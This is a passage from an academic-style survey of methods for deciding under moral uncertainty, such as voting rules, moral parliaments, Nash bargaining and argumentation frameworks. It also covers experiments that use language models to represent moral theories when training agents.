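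MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Tracy, who is almost certain that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know how much more, so she has 1% credence in each of 98 versions of this view, which disagree only in rare cases, and 2% in utilitarianism. On all 98 versions, she should choose an equal distribution over a slightly larger total, but My Favourite Theory requires her to choose the larger total because utilitarianism is the single theory in which she has the most credence. Gustafsson answers that this objection assumes either that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right or that the 98 versions belong together. The first assumption leads to cycles of preference like Jason's, and somebody with such preferences might keep paying for swaps until she was back where she started. If the second is true, there is a correct way to group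 theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. However, somebody still has to find it, because Gustafsson and Torpman's own proposal keeps the 98 versions apart.

Gustafsson now rejects the rule for a different reason, which a variation on the fund example can illustrate. Suppose the agent trusts Ana and Ben equally and will soon read a letter that raises its credence in one of them to 0.6. If the letter favours Ana, the agent will have to choose between a bold project, worth 5 by Ana's values and 1 by Ben's, and a safe project worth 4 by both. If the letter favours Ben, the choice will be the same except that the bold project will be worth 5 by Ben's values and 1 by Ana's. An agent that follows its favourite adviser always takes the bold project. If Ana is right, the letter has a 0.6 chance of favouring her, so by her values this plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always taking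 the safe project is worth 4. The same is true by Ben's values, so the agent follows a plan that it knows to be worse whoever is right, and showing this doesn't require comparing Ana's units with Ben's.

Many other rules make the same mistake. In a choice between two options, range normalisation, variance normalisation and the ranking method described below all follow the adviser with more credence. Gustafsson argues that a rule without a shared unit has no other basis for choosing, so it can avoid the mistake only by taking into account options that are no longer available. For example, the agent could choose a plan before reading the letter and then stick to it. Gustafsson objects that the agent would then be ignoring new moral evidence and giving one moment special authority over later ones. This objection is weaker for a fund than for a person, since a fund may have good reasons to bind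 itself to a written policy.

### Counting ranks

My Favourite Theory also ignores everything the other advisers say. MacAskill and colleagues describe Julia, a judge who is confident that the defendant is innocent. A crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She has credence in three theories:

| Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | convict | retrial | acquit |
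| 34% | retrial | acquit | convict |
| 31% | acquit | retrial | convict |

My Favourite Theory and the rule of picking the option most likely to be best both imply that Julia should convict. But she is 65% sure that convicting is the worst option, and certain that a retrial is at least second best.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating the theories (here, the advisers) as voters, each with votes in proportion to the agent's credence in it. They recommend the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method. For each adviser, an option scores the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The agent multiplies each score by its credence in that adviser and adds the results. A retrial scores 0.35 × 0 + 0.34 × 2 + 0.31 × 0 = 0.68, compared with −0.08 for acquittal and −0.60 for conviction.

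For the fund, the clinic scores 0.40 × 2 − 0.60 × 2 = −0.4, the school 0 and the wetland 0.4, so the wetland wins.

Voting theorists often prefer methods that choose an option whenever it would beat every other option in a two-way vote. MacAskill and colleagues reject such methods for moral uncertainty because becoming more confident in a theory can lead an agent to choose an option that the theory considers worse. In their example, a military commander raises her credence in one theory from about 6% to 25%. Under a well-known method of this kind, her choice then switches from arming her soldiers more heavily to bombing an ammunition factory, which that theory considers worse. The Borda count never has this effect. It is also the only method of awarding points by rank that declares a tie whenever, for every pair of options, each is equally likely to be ranked above the other.

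That second property is open to doubt. If an agent is evenly split between the ranking A, B, C and the reverse, the Borda count gives all three options the same score, though a cautious person would choose B. MacAskill and colleagues accept the tie because they don't assume that agents should avoid risk in other decisions.

More seriously, the Borda count treats every step in a ranking as the same size. The school would score 0 for the fund whether Ana gave it 8 out of 10 or 1 out of 10. MacAskill and colleagues therefore use the method only for theories that rank options without measuring how much better one is than another.

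Even then, the result depends on how the agent lists its options. Suppose the school could go on either of two sites, and every adviser slightly prefers the first. With four options to rank, the school on its better site scores 1.0 and beats the wetland, which scores 0.6. If instead the clinic had three possible sites, which every adviser ranked in the same order, the clinic on its best site would beat the wetland by 1.6 to 0.8. An agent could therefore make any of the three projects win by splitting the right one into several options.

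MacAskill replies by giving each option a size, as with the coloured gates. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, doubts that any natural way of setting the sizes would keep irrelevant details from affecting the result. He proposes the McKelvey uncovered set, a method based on two-way votes. Roughly, it rejects an option only if some other option beats it and does at least as well against all the rest. For the fund, it selects the wetland, which beats every rival by 0.60 to 0.40 however many sites the agent lists. Tarsney thinks his method mostly avoids the objection about the commander, but it often leaves several options, so the agent may need a further rule to choose among them.

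### Drawing an adviser at random

The agent could pick an adviser at random, giving each a chance equal to its credence in her, and do what she recommends. The clinic then has a 40% chance of being chosen and the wetland 60%. This gives every adviser some influence, and subdividing a project doesn't change its chances. It also gives the advisers no reason to misreport their favourites.

But a draw can never choose the school, which Ana would much prefer to the draw. By her scores, the draw is worth 4 out of 10 and the school 8. By Ben's, both are worth 6, and by Chloe's, the draw is worth 6 and the school 4. If the agent has 1% credence in an adviser who wants something that all the others consider monstrous, a draw also gives it a 1% chance of doing that thing. A draw doesn't avoid Gustafsson's problem either. In the example with the letter, drawing an adviser after reading it is worth 3.64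 by either adviser's values, still less than the 4 from always playing safe.

If the agent can divide its resources, it has little reason to gamble. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a donor, J, whose two moral theories agree about everything except whether her money should go to global health or to the far future. Neither theory favours risk, so under both, a certain donation is at least as good as a lottery with the same average. J could therefore give 60% of her money to one cause and 40% to the other instead of drawing lots for the whole sum.

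The fund can't do this because it has enough money for only one project. Even when dividing the money is possible, it can be wasteful. If half a budget went on draining a marsh and half on restoring it, both sides would have done better to agree on something else.

### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that an agent should imagine its moral theories sending delegates to a parliament in proportion to its credences, and he developed the idea with Toby Ord. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives a fuller version. The delegates can propose new options, trade votes on one question for votes on another, and agree on compromises before each of them votes.

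In an ordinary vote, the delegates of one theory could ignore all the others if they held 51% of the votes. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates bargain as if a lottery will follow, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. They call this proportional chances voting. Even a small minority then has some chance of imposing an option the majority hates, so the majority has a reason to make concessions. Once the votes are in, the agent takes the option with the most votes instead of holding the lottery, so that it won't end up with one that hardly any delegates supported.

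In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing her dinner. She would enjoy the pork pie most, then the linguine with clams, then the lentil curry.

| Credence | Kira's moral view | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Only human welfare counts | pie |
| 30% | Vertebrates count, and clams hardly matter | linguine |
| 10% | All animals count | curry |
| 20% | Eating pork is forbidden | linguine or curry |

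My Favourite Theory picks the pie, and the linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry because no delegate would object to it strongly. This is a judgement, since the example doesn't specify how much is at stake under each view. The parliament seems at least as likely to choose the linguine, because only 10 delegates in 100 object to it strongly and they have few votes to offer in exchange.

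In the fund's parliament, Ana's view has 40 delegates, Ben's 35 and Chloe's 25. If they make no deals, the lottery is the same as the random draw, worth 4 to Ana's delegates and 6 to each of the other groups. If Ana's and Ben's delegates agree to vote for the school, the lottery would give the school a 75% chance and the wetland 25%, worth 6 to Ana's delegates and 7 to Ben's. Both groups gain, so they have a reason to make the deal, though Chloe's delegates lose half a point. The agent then counts the votes and builds the school.

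This sensible-looking result depends on deceiving Ben's delegates, who expected 7 and got 6. If they had known that the option with the most votes would win, they would have joined Chloe's delegates, won by 60 to 40 and got the wetland, which is worth 10 to them. Newberry and Ord think the agent may assume that its imaginary delegates don't know the real procedure. But then the delegates haven't really consented to the outcome, and consent was much of a parliament's appeal. Newberry and Ord recognise that the members of a real parliament would find out, so the method wouldn't work for donors.

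Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can find compromises that averaging misses. Suppose option A is worth 10 on one theory and 1 on another, option B is worth 1 and 10, and option C is worth 5 on both. Whatever weights the agent gives the theories, A or B averages at least 5.5, so averaging never selects C, but a parliament could. However, a coin toss between A and B has an expected value of 5.5 on both theories, so delegates who judge gambles by their expected value would prefer the toss to C. The argument therefore works only if there is some reason to prefer a guaranteed moderate result to a fair gamble between extremes.

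A theory's number of delegates depends only on the agent's credence in it, so a theory can't gain influence by assigning extreme stakes to a decision. But if the delegates meet separately for each decision, they can't concede one that matters little to them in return for winning one that matters a great deal. They may then make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than some other series. A single meeting about every choice the agent will ever face would solve this, but nobody could work out what it would decide. Newberry and Ord leave the timing of meetings to common sense. They also admit that fully specifying the parliament may be about as hard as designing an ideal government.

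### Nash bargaining

A formula can replace the imagined negotiations. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, apply a version of the solution to bargaining problems that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Let *U*ᵢ be an option's value by adviser *i*'s scores, and *d*ᵢ the value of the fallback, which is what happens if the bargainers fail to agree. The agent considers only options that are at least as good as the fallback for everyone, and chooses the one that maximises

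(*U*₁ − *d*₁)^*c*₁ × (*U*₂ − *d*₂)^*c*₂ × … × (*U*ₙ − *d*ₙ)^*c*ₙ,

where *c*ᵢ is the agent's credence in adviser *i*.

This formula doesn't need a shared unit. If Chloe marks out of 100 instead of 10, every product is multiplied by 10^0.25, so their order stays the same. Nash showed that for bargainers of equal power, maximising the product is the only rule that meets four conditions: its choice doesn't depend on the scale each bargainer uses, it treats the bargainers alike, it never chooses an option if another is better for everyone, and its choice doesn't change when a rejected option is removed and the fallback stays the same.

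To apply the formula to the fund, suppose the agent may choose a lottery between projects, and let each adviser's fallback be her worst project, which scores 0. The best lottery gives the clinic no chance. If the school has probability *s* and the wetland 1 − *s*, the lottery is worth 8*s* to Ana, 10 − 4*s* to Ben and 10 − 6*s* to Chloe, marking out of 10. The agent therefore maximises

(8*s*)^0.40 × (10 − 4*s*)^0.35 × (10 − 6*s*)^0.25.

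The product is 6.06 when *s* is 60%, 6.21 when it is 80% and 6.08 when it is 100%. It is highest when *s* is about 80%, so the school gets an 80% chance and the wetland 20%.

If instead the agent would draw an adviser at random when bargaining failed, the fallback would be worth 4 to Ana and 6 to each of the others. The agent would then maximise

(8*s* − 4)^0.40 × (4 − 4*s*)^0.35 × (4 − 6*s*)^0.25,

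which gives the school about 59% and the wetland 41%.

| Expected score out of 10 | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Bargain with the worst project as fallback | 6.4 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Bargain with the random draw as fallback | 4.7 | 7.6 | 6.4 |

The advisers' values and the agent's credences are the same in both bargains. Changing the fallback moves 21 percentage points from the school to the wetland, because a random draw would already give Ben and Chloe more than half of what they want. Chloe would refuse the first bargain if she could insist on a draw.

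The fallback matters even more if the agent has to choose one project outright. With the worst project as the fallback, the clinic and the wetland both have a product of zero, so the agent chooses the school. With the random draw as the fallback, none of the projects is acceptable to everyone, since the school is worth only 4 to Chloe.

Donors may have a real fallback, such as taking their money back. A moral theory can't withdraw, so the agent has to invent a fallback for it. If the agent uses each theory's worst option, irrelevant options can affect the result again. Suppose the fund adds the landfill, which Ana scores at −10 and the others score at 0. Ana's fallback becomes much worse, so she has more to lose if the negotiations fail. The school's chance then falls from 80% to about 8%, although nobody wants the landfill. Adding the landfill changes nothing if the fallback is the random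 draw.

Bargaining limits the influence of an adviser to whom the agent gives little credence, however high she says the stakes are. But when the agent can't use lotteries and the fallback is each adviser's worst option, any adviser with more than zero credence can veto the option she likes least. If the fund gave 1% credence to a fourth adviser who ranked the school last, every project would be some adviser's worst option, so every project would have a product of zero.

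In a 2019 draft of *A bargaining theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that maximising expected choiceworthiness was better than bargaining. In the published version, they call this an open question. They found that bargaining had many of the advantages people hoped for from a moral parliament, but so did averaging scores on a scale derived from each theory's own structure. The fund's results fit that finding, since normalised averaging also chose the school over the wetland by a small margin.

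### Arrow's theorem

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no rule for combining rankings can have every property people would like it to have. His theorem covers any rule that turns several people's rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. No such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

1. It accepts any set of rankings and always produces an overall ranking without cycles.
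2. It ranks one option above another if everybody does.
3. It decides between two options by looking only at how people rank those two.
4. It has no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail.

The difficulty is easiest to see for rules that treat all people and all options alike. Suppose three people each hold one of the three rankings in Jason's example, so that two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A rule that compares one pair at a time must treat all three comparisons the same way. If the majority wins, the result is a cycle. If every two-to-one split counts as a tie, the rule fails for the rankings ABC, BAC and ACB, because A ties with B and B ties with C, so A must tie with C, although everybody prefers A to C. Arrow's proof extends the result to rules that treat people or options unequally.

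Each rule for combining the advisers' judgements has a drawback. Under My Favourite Theory, one adviser is a dictator for as long as the agent's credences stay the same. The Borda count and normalised scoring break the third condition, so adding or removing a project can reverse the order in which they rank the other two. Deciding every pair by a weighted vote produces cycles, and Newberry and Ord admit that their parliament can produce them too. The theorem doesn't apply to drawing an adviser at random, because this produces a lottery instead of a ranking.

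Nash bargaining uses the strength of the advisers' preferences as well as their rankings. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that knowing these strengths isn't enough to avoid Arrow's result if they share no unit. Nash bargaining breaks the third condition, because its choice between two projects depends on the fallback, which can depend on other projects.

If the advisers' judgements share a unit, the agent can compare one adviser's losses with another's gains, and maximising expected choiceworthiness can then satisfy versions of all four of Arrow's conditions. Arrow's theorem is therefore a good reason to look hard for a shared unit before turning to rules that don't need one.

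### What people consider a good compromise

Every rule has some defect, so philosophers often choose between rules by asking which gives the most sensible answer in an invented case. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, put such cases to members of the public in the United States and compared adding utilities with multiplying them, as Nash bargaining does.

Participants imagined that their local health department was considering three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups, and chose which one was "the best compromise". The proposals would shorten waits, shorten journeys, lengthen lives or cut the cost of a visit. In one scenario, a proposal would save one group $1 a visit and the other two groups $101 each, while another would save every group $51. The first has the larger sum of savings, 203 to 153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 to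 10,201.

Moore and colleagues built every scenario of this type in which each benefit was 1, 51 or 101. The sum and the product disagreed in only 162 of the 19,657 scenarios, and the main test used 18 of these. There were four groups of 102 participants. One group saw only the numbers, and the other three also saw a chart whose area represented the sum, a chart whose volume represented the product, or both charts.

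| Answers per condition | Numbers only | With charts | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the larger product (of 216) | 116 | 145 to 165 | 72 |
| Chose the larger sum (of 216) | 37 | 24 to 38 | 72 |
| Chose the proposal favoured by both (of 132) | 56 | 85 to 100 | 44 |

People clearly preferred the option with the larger product, whichever chart they saw. The last row suggests that many of those who saw only numbers had trouble following the task, so the results with charts are more informative. Participants also preferred the option with the largest product to the one that helped the worst-off group most, and to the one with the highest sum after a penalty for inequality.

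The experiment is weaker evidence for multiplication than for dividing benefits evenly. The product favours equal shares partly because the benefits start from almost nothing. If each benefit were $100 larger, the uneven proposal would have the larger product, 4,080,501 to 3,442,951, though the differences between the groups would be the same. Moore and colleagues didn't vary this starting point, so their results don't show whether people would then choose the uneven proposal.

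It also matters that the participants were dividing benefits between groups of people. Their preference for equal shares may have no bearing on moral uncertainty, since a theory, as Sepielli points out, can't be treated unfairly. The evidence is more useful for donors, who are more likely to accept an arrangement that most people consider a good compromise. But an agent trying to recover a founder's wishes needs accuracy, and popular opinion about compromise doesn't show what the founder wanted.

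Adding and multiplying can still often give different answers. When Moore and colleagues drew the benefits at random from 1 to 101, the two methods gave different answers about 17% of the time. The answers also differed in 15% of cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of everyday dilemmas with weights for the values on each side, but in only 0.7% of cases from Moral Machine, a large survey about driverless cars.

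### Matching the rule to the situation

The best rule depends on who the advisers are and what they can report. When the advisers are donors, the credences in the table stand for shares of the decision.

| Situation | Reasonable rule | Fund's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The advisers are trying to report the same values | Estimate those values with Bayes' rule | depends on how reliable each adviser is |
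| The advisers are moral theories with a shared unit | Maximise expected choiceworthiness | school if Chloe's marks need dividing by ten, wetland if she means them |
| The theories give scores but share no unit | Normalised scoring over a wide, fixed set of options | school, by a small margin |
| The theories give only rankings, and the options are clearly distinct | Borda count | wetland |
| The theories give only rankings, and the list of options is arbitrary | Two-way votes, as in Tarsney's method | wetland |
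| The advisers are donors and the money is divisible | Divide it by share and let the donors trade | not available |
| The donors must agree on one project and have a real fallback | Nash bargaining | lottery, with 59% for the school if the fallback is a random draw |
| The donors can't agree, and every favourite is tolerable to the others | Random draw by share | 40% clinic, 60% wetland |
| The agent knows only its credences and each theory's favourite | The option most likely to be best | wetland |

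## Using the advisers' reasons and the situation

All these rules take the advisers' scores, rankings or favourites as input. They therefore treat two advisers who each give the clinic 8 the same way, even if one is applying a principle she is sure of and the other is relying on a forecast that could easily be wrong. An agent that knows about this difference should be able to use it when combining their judgements.

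### Trust that depends on the situation

Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue in *Accounting for Context* that an agent's credences in moral theories should change with its circumstances. People usually state their moral views about simplified cases, such as trolley problems, where the result of each choice is certain. A robot has to predict the results, often quickly and with limited computing power. When its predictions are poor, it should put less trust in advice based on consequences than in a rule it can apply without predicting anything. But it should trust its rules less in situations their makers didn't foresee. For example, following a ban on vehicles in a park would be a mistake when an ambulance needs to get in.

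Their example is another firefighting robot, this time in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. It can save only one of two rooms. The left room holds insulin, which could save many diabetics if the blockade continues. The right room holds an unconscious patient. The robot predicts that the blockade will continue, but a more thorough analysis would have shown that it will probably end soon.

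Szabo and Modgil give each theory a separate credence for each action. Let *g*(*a*, *t*) be a number, above 0 and at most 1, for how far the situation allows theory *t* to judge action *a* well. The agent's adjusted credence is

*c*ₐ(*t*) ∝ *c*(*t*) × *g*(*a*, *t*),

with one such factor for each relevant feature of the situation. A more cautious version takes the smallest of these numbers instead of multiplying them.

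Suppose the robot starts with credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a duty-based theory. Its utilitarian calculation about the insulin is unreliable, so *g* is 0.1 there and 1 everywhere else. For the left room, multiplying each credence by *g* gives 0.06 and 0.40, which rescale to 0.13 and 0.87. For the right room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

In Szabo and Modgil's calculation, the left room is worth 1 under the utilitarian theory and 0 under the duty-based theory, and the right room is worth 0 and 3 respectively. The cautious version gives the left room an average of 0.2 and the right room 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. It would have done the same without the adjustment, because the left room's unadjusted average was only 0.6.

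### Overruling a unanimous verdict

The second example replaces the duty-based theory with two-level utilitarianism, which follows a rule where one exists and calculates consequences otherwise. It has a rule about saving the patient but none about insulin. The robot's computer is now so weak that *g* is 0.1 for every judgement except the one based on the rule.

| | Left room: score | Left room: credence | Right room: score | Right room: credence |
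|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Average | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The left room is better on both theories, but the robot goes right, which breaks the Pareto condition. Szabo and Modgil prove that the same thing can happen whenever the situation can change the credences enough and the rule for combining scores responds to those credences. Expected choiceworthiness is such a rule, with either version of their adjustment.

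They defend the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their account of a well-known case, each department at the University of California, Berkeley admitted a higher proportion of women than of men, but the university as a whole admitted a lower proportion, because women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants. In the robot's case, the theories correspond to the departments. Two-level utilitarianism scores both rooms highly, and the right room gets most of its weight from that theory.

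The comparison with Berkeley's admissions explains the reversal but doesn't justify it. Anyone asking whether Berkeley treated women unfairly should look at the figures for each department rather than the combined figure, because the departments made the decisions. By analogy, the robot should follow the verdict its theories share.

Unlike ordinary averaging, the method also makes the robot's choice depend on where a theory's zero is set. In the table, the second theory's scores are the first theory's plus 3. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores should make no difference, but it gives the left room an average of 1 and the right room 0, so the robot goes left. In addition, if exactly one theory is right, the probability that a particular theory is the right one can't depend on which room the robot is considering.

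The Pareto condition should be dropped in a different kind of case, where the advisers are estimating the same quantity. For example, two surveyors might measure the heights of two hills above a marker. The first reports 1 and 0, and the second reports 4 and 3. If their errors are independent and the second surveyor's figure for the second hill is by far the most reliable of the four, the best estimates could well be 2.2 and 2.61. The second hill is then probably higher, although both surveyors put it lower. The founder's employees could be in this position if they all scored projects on one scale with an agreed zero, but rival moral theories are not in this position.

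When the advisers are theories, the agent can respect Szabo and Modgil's point by correcting its forecast and leaving its credences in the theories unchanged. Suppose that on act utilitarianism the right room scores 0, while the left room scores 1 if the blockade continues and −1 if it ends. Once the robot thinks the blockade will probably end, the left room's expected score falls below 0. Every score is 3 higher on the two-level theory, so there the left room's expected score falls below 3, which is the right room's score. The right room now scores higher on both theories, so the robot goes right. An agent can even use different credences in different decisions without breaking the condition, as long as it uses the same credences for every option within a decision.

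### Letting the advisers argue

Choosing the values of *g* requires a reason to trust one judgement less than another, which a conversation can provide. Szabo and Modgil imagine Sally, whose computer assistant suggests holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote. She prefers Malaga because of the carbon footprint, but the assistant reminds her that she has insisted on good-value hotels before, which favours Lanzarote. Sally answers that she'll hardly be in the hotel. The assistant learns from this when price matters to her, which it could not have learned from a revised score.

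*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that settles disputes of this kind between a machine's stakeholders, such as its owners, its manufacturer and the police. The paper's example is a smart speaker that may overhear evidence of a crime. Since the stakeholders can't be on call, each writes down norms in advance. Some norms impose duties, some define what counts as what, and some grant exceptions. The program builds arguments from these norms and the facts, and records which arguments defeat which. It accepts an argument if no other argument defeats it, or if the program has rejected all those that do. It rejects an argument if an accepted one defeats it.

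The fund could use the same method. Suppose its advisers argue as follows about the clinic:

- **A (Ana):** The fund should build the clinic, because its first duty is to the sick.
- **B (Ben):** The fund should not build it, because the site is protected land.
- **C (Chloe):** The fund may build on protected land if the building provides an essential service, and a clinic does.

A and B defeat each other, and C defeats B. Nothing defeats C, so the program accepts it and rejects B. Only B defeats A, so the program accepts A as well, and the fund builds the clinic. Chloe's argument decides the matter in the clinic's favour, even though she gave the clinic the lowest possible score.

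Now suppose Chloe's norms include the exception for essential services but don't define them, while Ana's norms classify clinics as essential services but don't include the exception. Neither adviser can produce argument C alone, but the program finds it in its second stage, when it pools everyone's norms.

If there is no exception, A and B continue to defeat each other, and the program can accept either but not both. In that case alone, the program applies rules about whose view takes precedence in the circumstances, such as a rule that Ben prevails on questions about land. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in an earlier version of the paper, use the example of a smart house that detects the smell of marijuana in a teenager's room to show why circumstances matter. The state may want the house to tell the police, while the parents consider it a family matter. In a hospital, the same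 smell might come from a patient who is allowed to smoke marijuana.

This procedure has two advantages over adding scores. Repeating an argument doesn't strengthen it, so an adviser who copies Ben adds nothing. The agent can also explain its decision by listing the arguments it accepted and rejected. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) suggests that people find such explanations easier to follow because arguments show what caused what.

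But the program can apply only norms that someone has written, and it ignores credences and stakes. Chloe's exception defeats Ben's objection whether the agent's credence in her is 0.25 or 0.01, and whether the marsh is tiny or the last of its kind. When the third stage is needed, the result is much like My Favourite Theory with a different favourite for each subject.

### Adding weights to arguments

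Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, restore some of this information by giving each attack on an argument a weight. The user sets an "inconsistency budget", the weight of the heaviest attack the program may ignore.

In their example, a care robot brings medicine to a patient who refuses it. Acting for the patient's good favours giving the medicine, and respecting her autonomy favours withholding it. The risk to her health has a weight of 7 and her refusal a weight of 9. An argument is only as strong as the weakest fact it depends on. Each principle's attack on the other depends on both facts, so both attacks have a weight of 7.

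With a budget of zero, the program finds two consistent positions, one for each principle. With a budget of 7, it can keep both principles, but it then supports giving the medicine with a weight of 7 and withholding it with a weight of 9. Baldi and colleagues treat this as a slight recommendation to withhold the medicine, which a human operator may overrule.

They deliberately weight facts rather than principles. However, comparing a 7 for danger with a 9 for reluctance assumes that a point of danger matters as much as a point of reluctance. The agent had the same problem with Ana's and Chloe's marks. The recommendation is also fragile, because a patient elsewhere in the paper with the same ratings for illness and mental capacity has a risk of 95%, which would change the recommendation to giving the medicine.

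A different approach compares people's reasons without adding them up. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) starts from T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is permissible if it follows principles nobody could reasonably reject. Each argument in the framework normally states one person's reason, and the number of people who share that reason does not matter. So although 60 residents who mildly enjoy birds would outvote 40 with sick children, one parent's objection could defeat the arguments of all 60.

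The agent still has to judge whose reason is stronger, so it needs some comparison between people. The framework also counts only reasons about the interests of the individuals affected. Ben could object that he would miss the marsh, but not that the marsh deserves protection for its own sake. If the agent is unsure whether Ben is right about that, the framework isn't a neutral way to decide, because it excludes his reason from the start.

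### Language models that speak for moral theories

Norms written in advance cover only the situations their writers foresaw. A language model can comment on almost any situation, so some researchers have used models to represent moral theories.

In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki trained three copies of a language model, one each on examples of utilitarian, duty-based and virtue-based judgements. They normalised the outputs by their standard deviations and combined them by expected choiceworthiness. They gave the theories equal credence because a survey of philosophers had found similar support for each (31% to 37%). The combined judgements agreed to some extent with common-sense morality. But the people who labelled the utilitarian examples had rated well-being only for the person in each sentence, whereas a utilitarian would count everyone affected.

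Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, use a model's judgements to train another agent:

1. They train the agent on its task alone, with no moral guidance.
2. They describe each situation in words to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and ask for five judgements. Each request assigns a credence of 1 to one of five approaches (consequentialist, duty-based, virtue, care or social justice) and 0 to the rest. The model replies with a probability for each action, and these sum to 1.
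3. They merge the five replies into one probability for each action.
4. They train the agent again. Its reward is now the merged probability of the action it takes, minus a penalty for departing from the policy it learned in step 1.

In the first test, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid to fetch milk. Eleven babies are in the room, five crying and six asleep. When the robot passes through a baby's square, it calms the baby if it is crying and wakes it if it is asleep. In the second test, a car drives for 300 time steps on a five-lane road. It should avoid collisions, change lanes rarely and rescue grandmothers stranded in traffic by driving through their positions.

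Dubey and colleagues compared the result with the original agent, an agent trained on a reward they wrote by hand, and one trained on "human" feedback. This feedback came from simulated random walks that favoured the moral goals, rather than from people.

In the milk test, the handwritten reward of +1 for a crying baby and −1 for a sleeping one worked best. The language model's guidance did better than the simulated human feedback, but the robot still did not always find an ideal path. GPT-4o-mini sometimes wrote that a baby was asleep to the right and that waking it would be wrong, but went right anyway because the milk was in that direction. A larger model, GPT-4o, handled a similar prompt better, so this weakness probably matters less with today's models.

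The driving test was more favourable. A handwritten reward of 400 for each rescue and 20 for staying in lane produced the most rescues, but also too many collisions and lane changes. The agent with simulated human feedback rescued about 10 grandmothers and had about 4 collisions. The agent guided by the language model rescued more grandmothers than that, and its driving suffered less than that of the agent with the handwritten reward. It still collided more often than the original agent, which ignored the grandmothers.

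### Merging beliefs with Dempster's rule

Dubey and colleagues merge the five judgements with a method from engineering that combines readings from several sensors. It relies on Dempster–Shafer theory, in which a source can assign belief to a set of possibilities as well as to single ones. For example, a forecaster who has no idea whether it will rain can put all her belief on "rain or no rain" instead of claiming that the odds are even.

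Let *m*₁(*A*) be the belief that the first source assigns to the set *A*, and *m*₂(*B*) the belief that the second assigns to *B*. Dempster's rule gives a set *C* the combined belief

*m*(*C*) = Σ *m*₁(*A*) *m*₂(*B*) / (1 − *K*),

where the sum covers every pair of sets whose overlap is exactly *C*. *K* is the total of the products for pairs that don't overlap at all, so it measures how much the sources conflict. The rule throws the conflicting part away and scales up whatever is left.

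Rescaling gives bad results when little belief is left. If the sources assign belief only to single actions, the rule multiplies their probabilities and rescales the results, which is how the agent concluded that Alice wanted pasta. Suppose one source gives 0.99 to driving straight on and 0.01 to steering right, while another gives 0.99 to steering left and 0.01 to steering right. *K* is then 0.9999, and steering right gets 0.0001/0.0001 = 1. If the sources have no overlap, the rule divides by zero.

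Dubey and colleagues avoid this with a refinement by Fuyuan Xiao. It first measures how far each source's probabilities are from the others' and gives less weight to the outliers. It then adjusts the weights in favour of less confident sources, averages all the sources, and uses Dempster's rule to combine the average with itself, once for each source after the first. For the two sources above, the average is 0.495 each for straight on and left, and 0.01 for right. Combining it with itself gives just under 50% each for straight on and left, and about 0.02% for right.

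One of the two new problems with the refinement is that it gives less weight to an approach that disagrees with the rest. Suppose four of the five approaches give 60% to straight on and 40% to left, and the fifth gives the reverse. Each of the four is, on average, a quarter as far from the others as the fifth is, so each gets four times the fifth's weight, and the fifth gets about 6% of the total instead of 20%. That is sensible if the fifth is a broken sensor. But a moral theory that disagrees with the rest may be the only one that takes account of something important, and the agent's credence in it should not fall merely because it is in a minority.

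The second problem is false confidence. The weighted average gives straight on 59%, or odds of 10 to 7. Combining five copies of that average raises the odds to the fifth power, about 5.9 to 1, so straight on ends up with 86%, even though no approach gave it more than 60% and the agent has learned nothing since it took the average.

The language model assigns all its belief to single actions, so the method also does not use the theory's main advantage, which is that a source can express ignorance. The probabilities do not show how much is at stake either. As Takeshita and colleagues point out, the probability a model assigns to a label is not a measure of choiceworthiness. One approach might give an action 0.9 because the alternative is slightly rude, and another might give it 0.9 because the alternative is fatal.

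Dubey and colleagues compared Xiao's method with majority voting, plain averaging and taking the highest belief in each action. Xiao's method did best on most of the moral goals, though not on lane changes. Taking the highest belief gave similar results in the milk test, and voting led to a similar number of rescues. Two small simulated tasks are not enough to show that the method's added complexity is worthwhile.

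### Whether five prompts are five advisers

All five judgements come from one model, whose background instructions describe all five approaches, but the prompts still make a difference. The model came closest to ideal behaviour towards crying babies under the care prompt, while under the consequentialist prompt it kept the car in its lane and rescued fewer grandmothers. When Dubey and colleagues asked it simply to be "a moral agent", it woke more babies and calmed fewer than under any of the five approaches.

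On questions of fact, however, the five prompts are closer to a single adviser. If GPT-4o-mini misreads the grid under one prompt, it may well misread it under all five. As with human advisers, the agent should make its own forecast and use each prompt only to judge how good the outcomes are. It could then weight these judgements by its credence in each theory, which doesn't require them to be independent.

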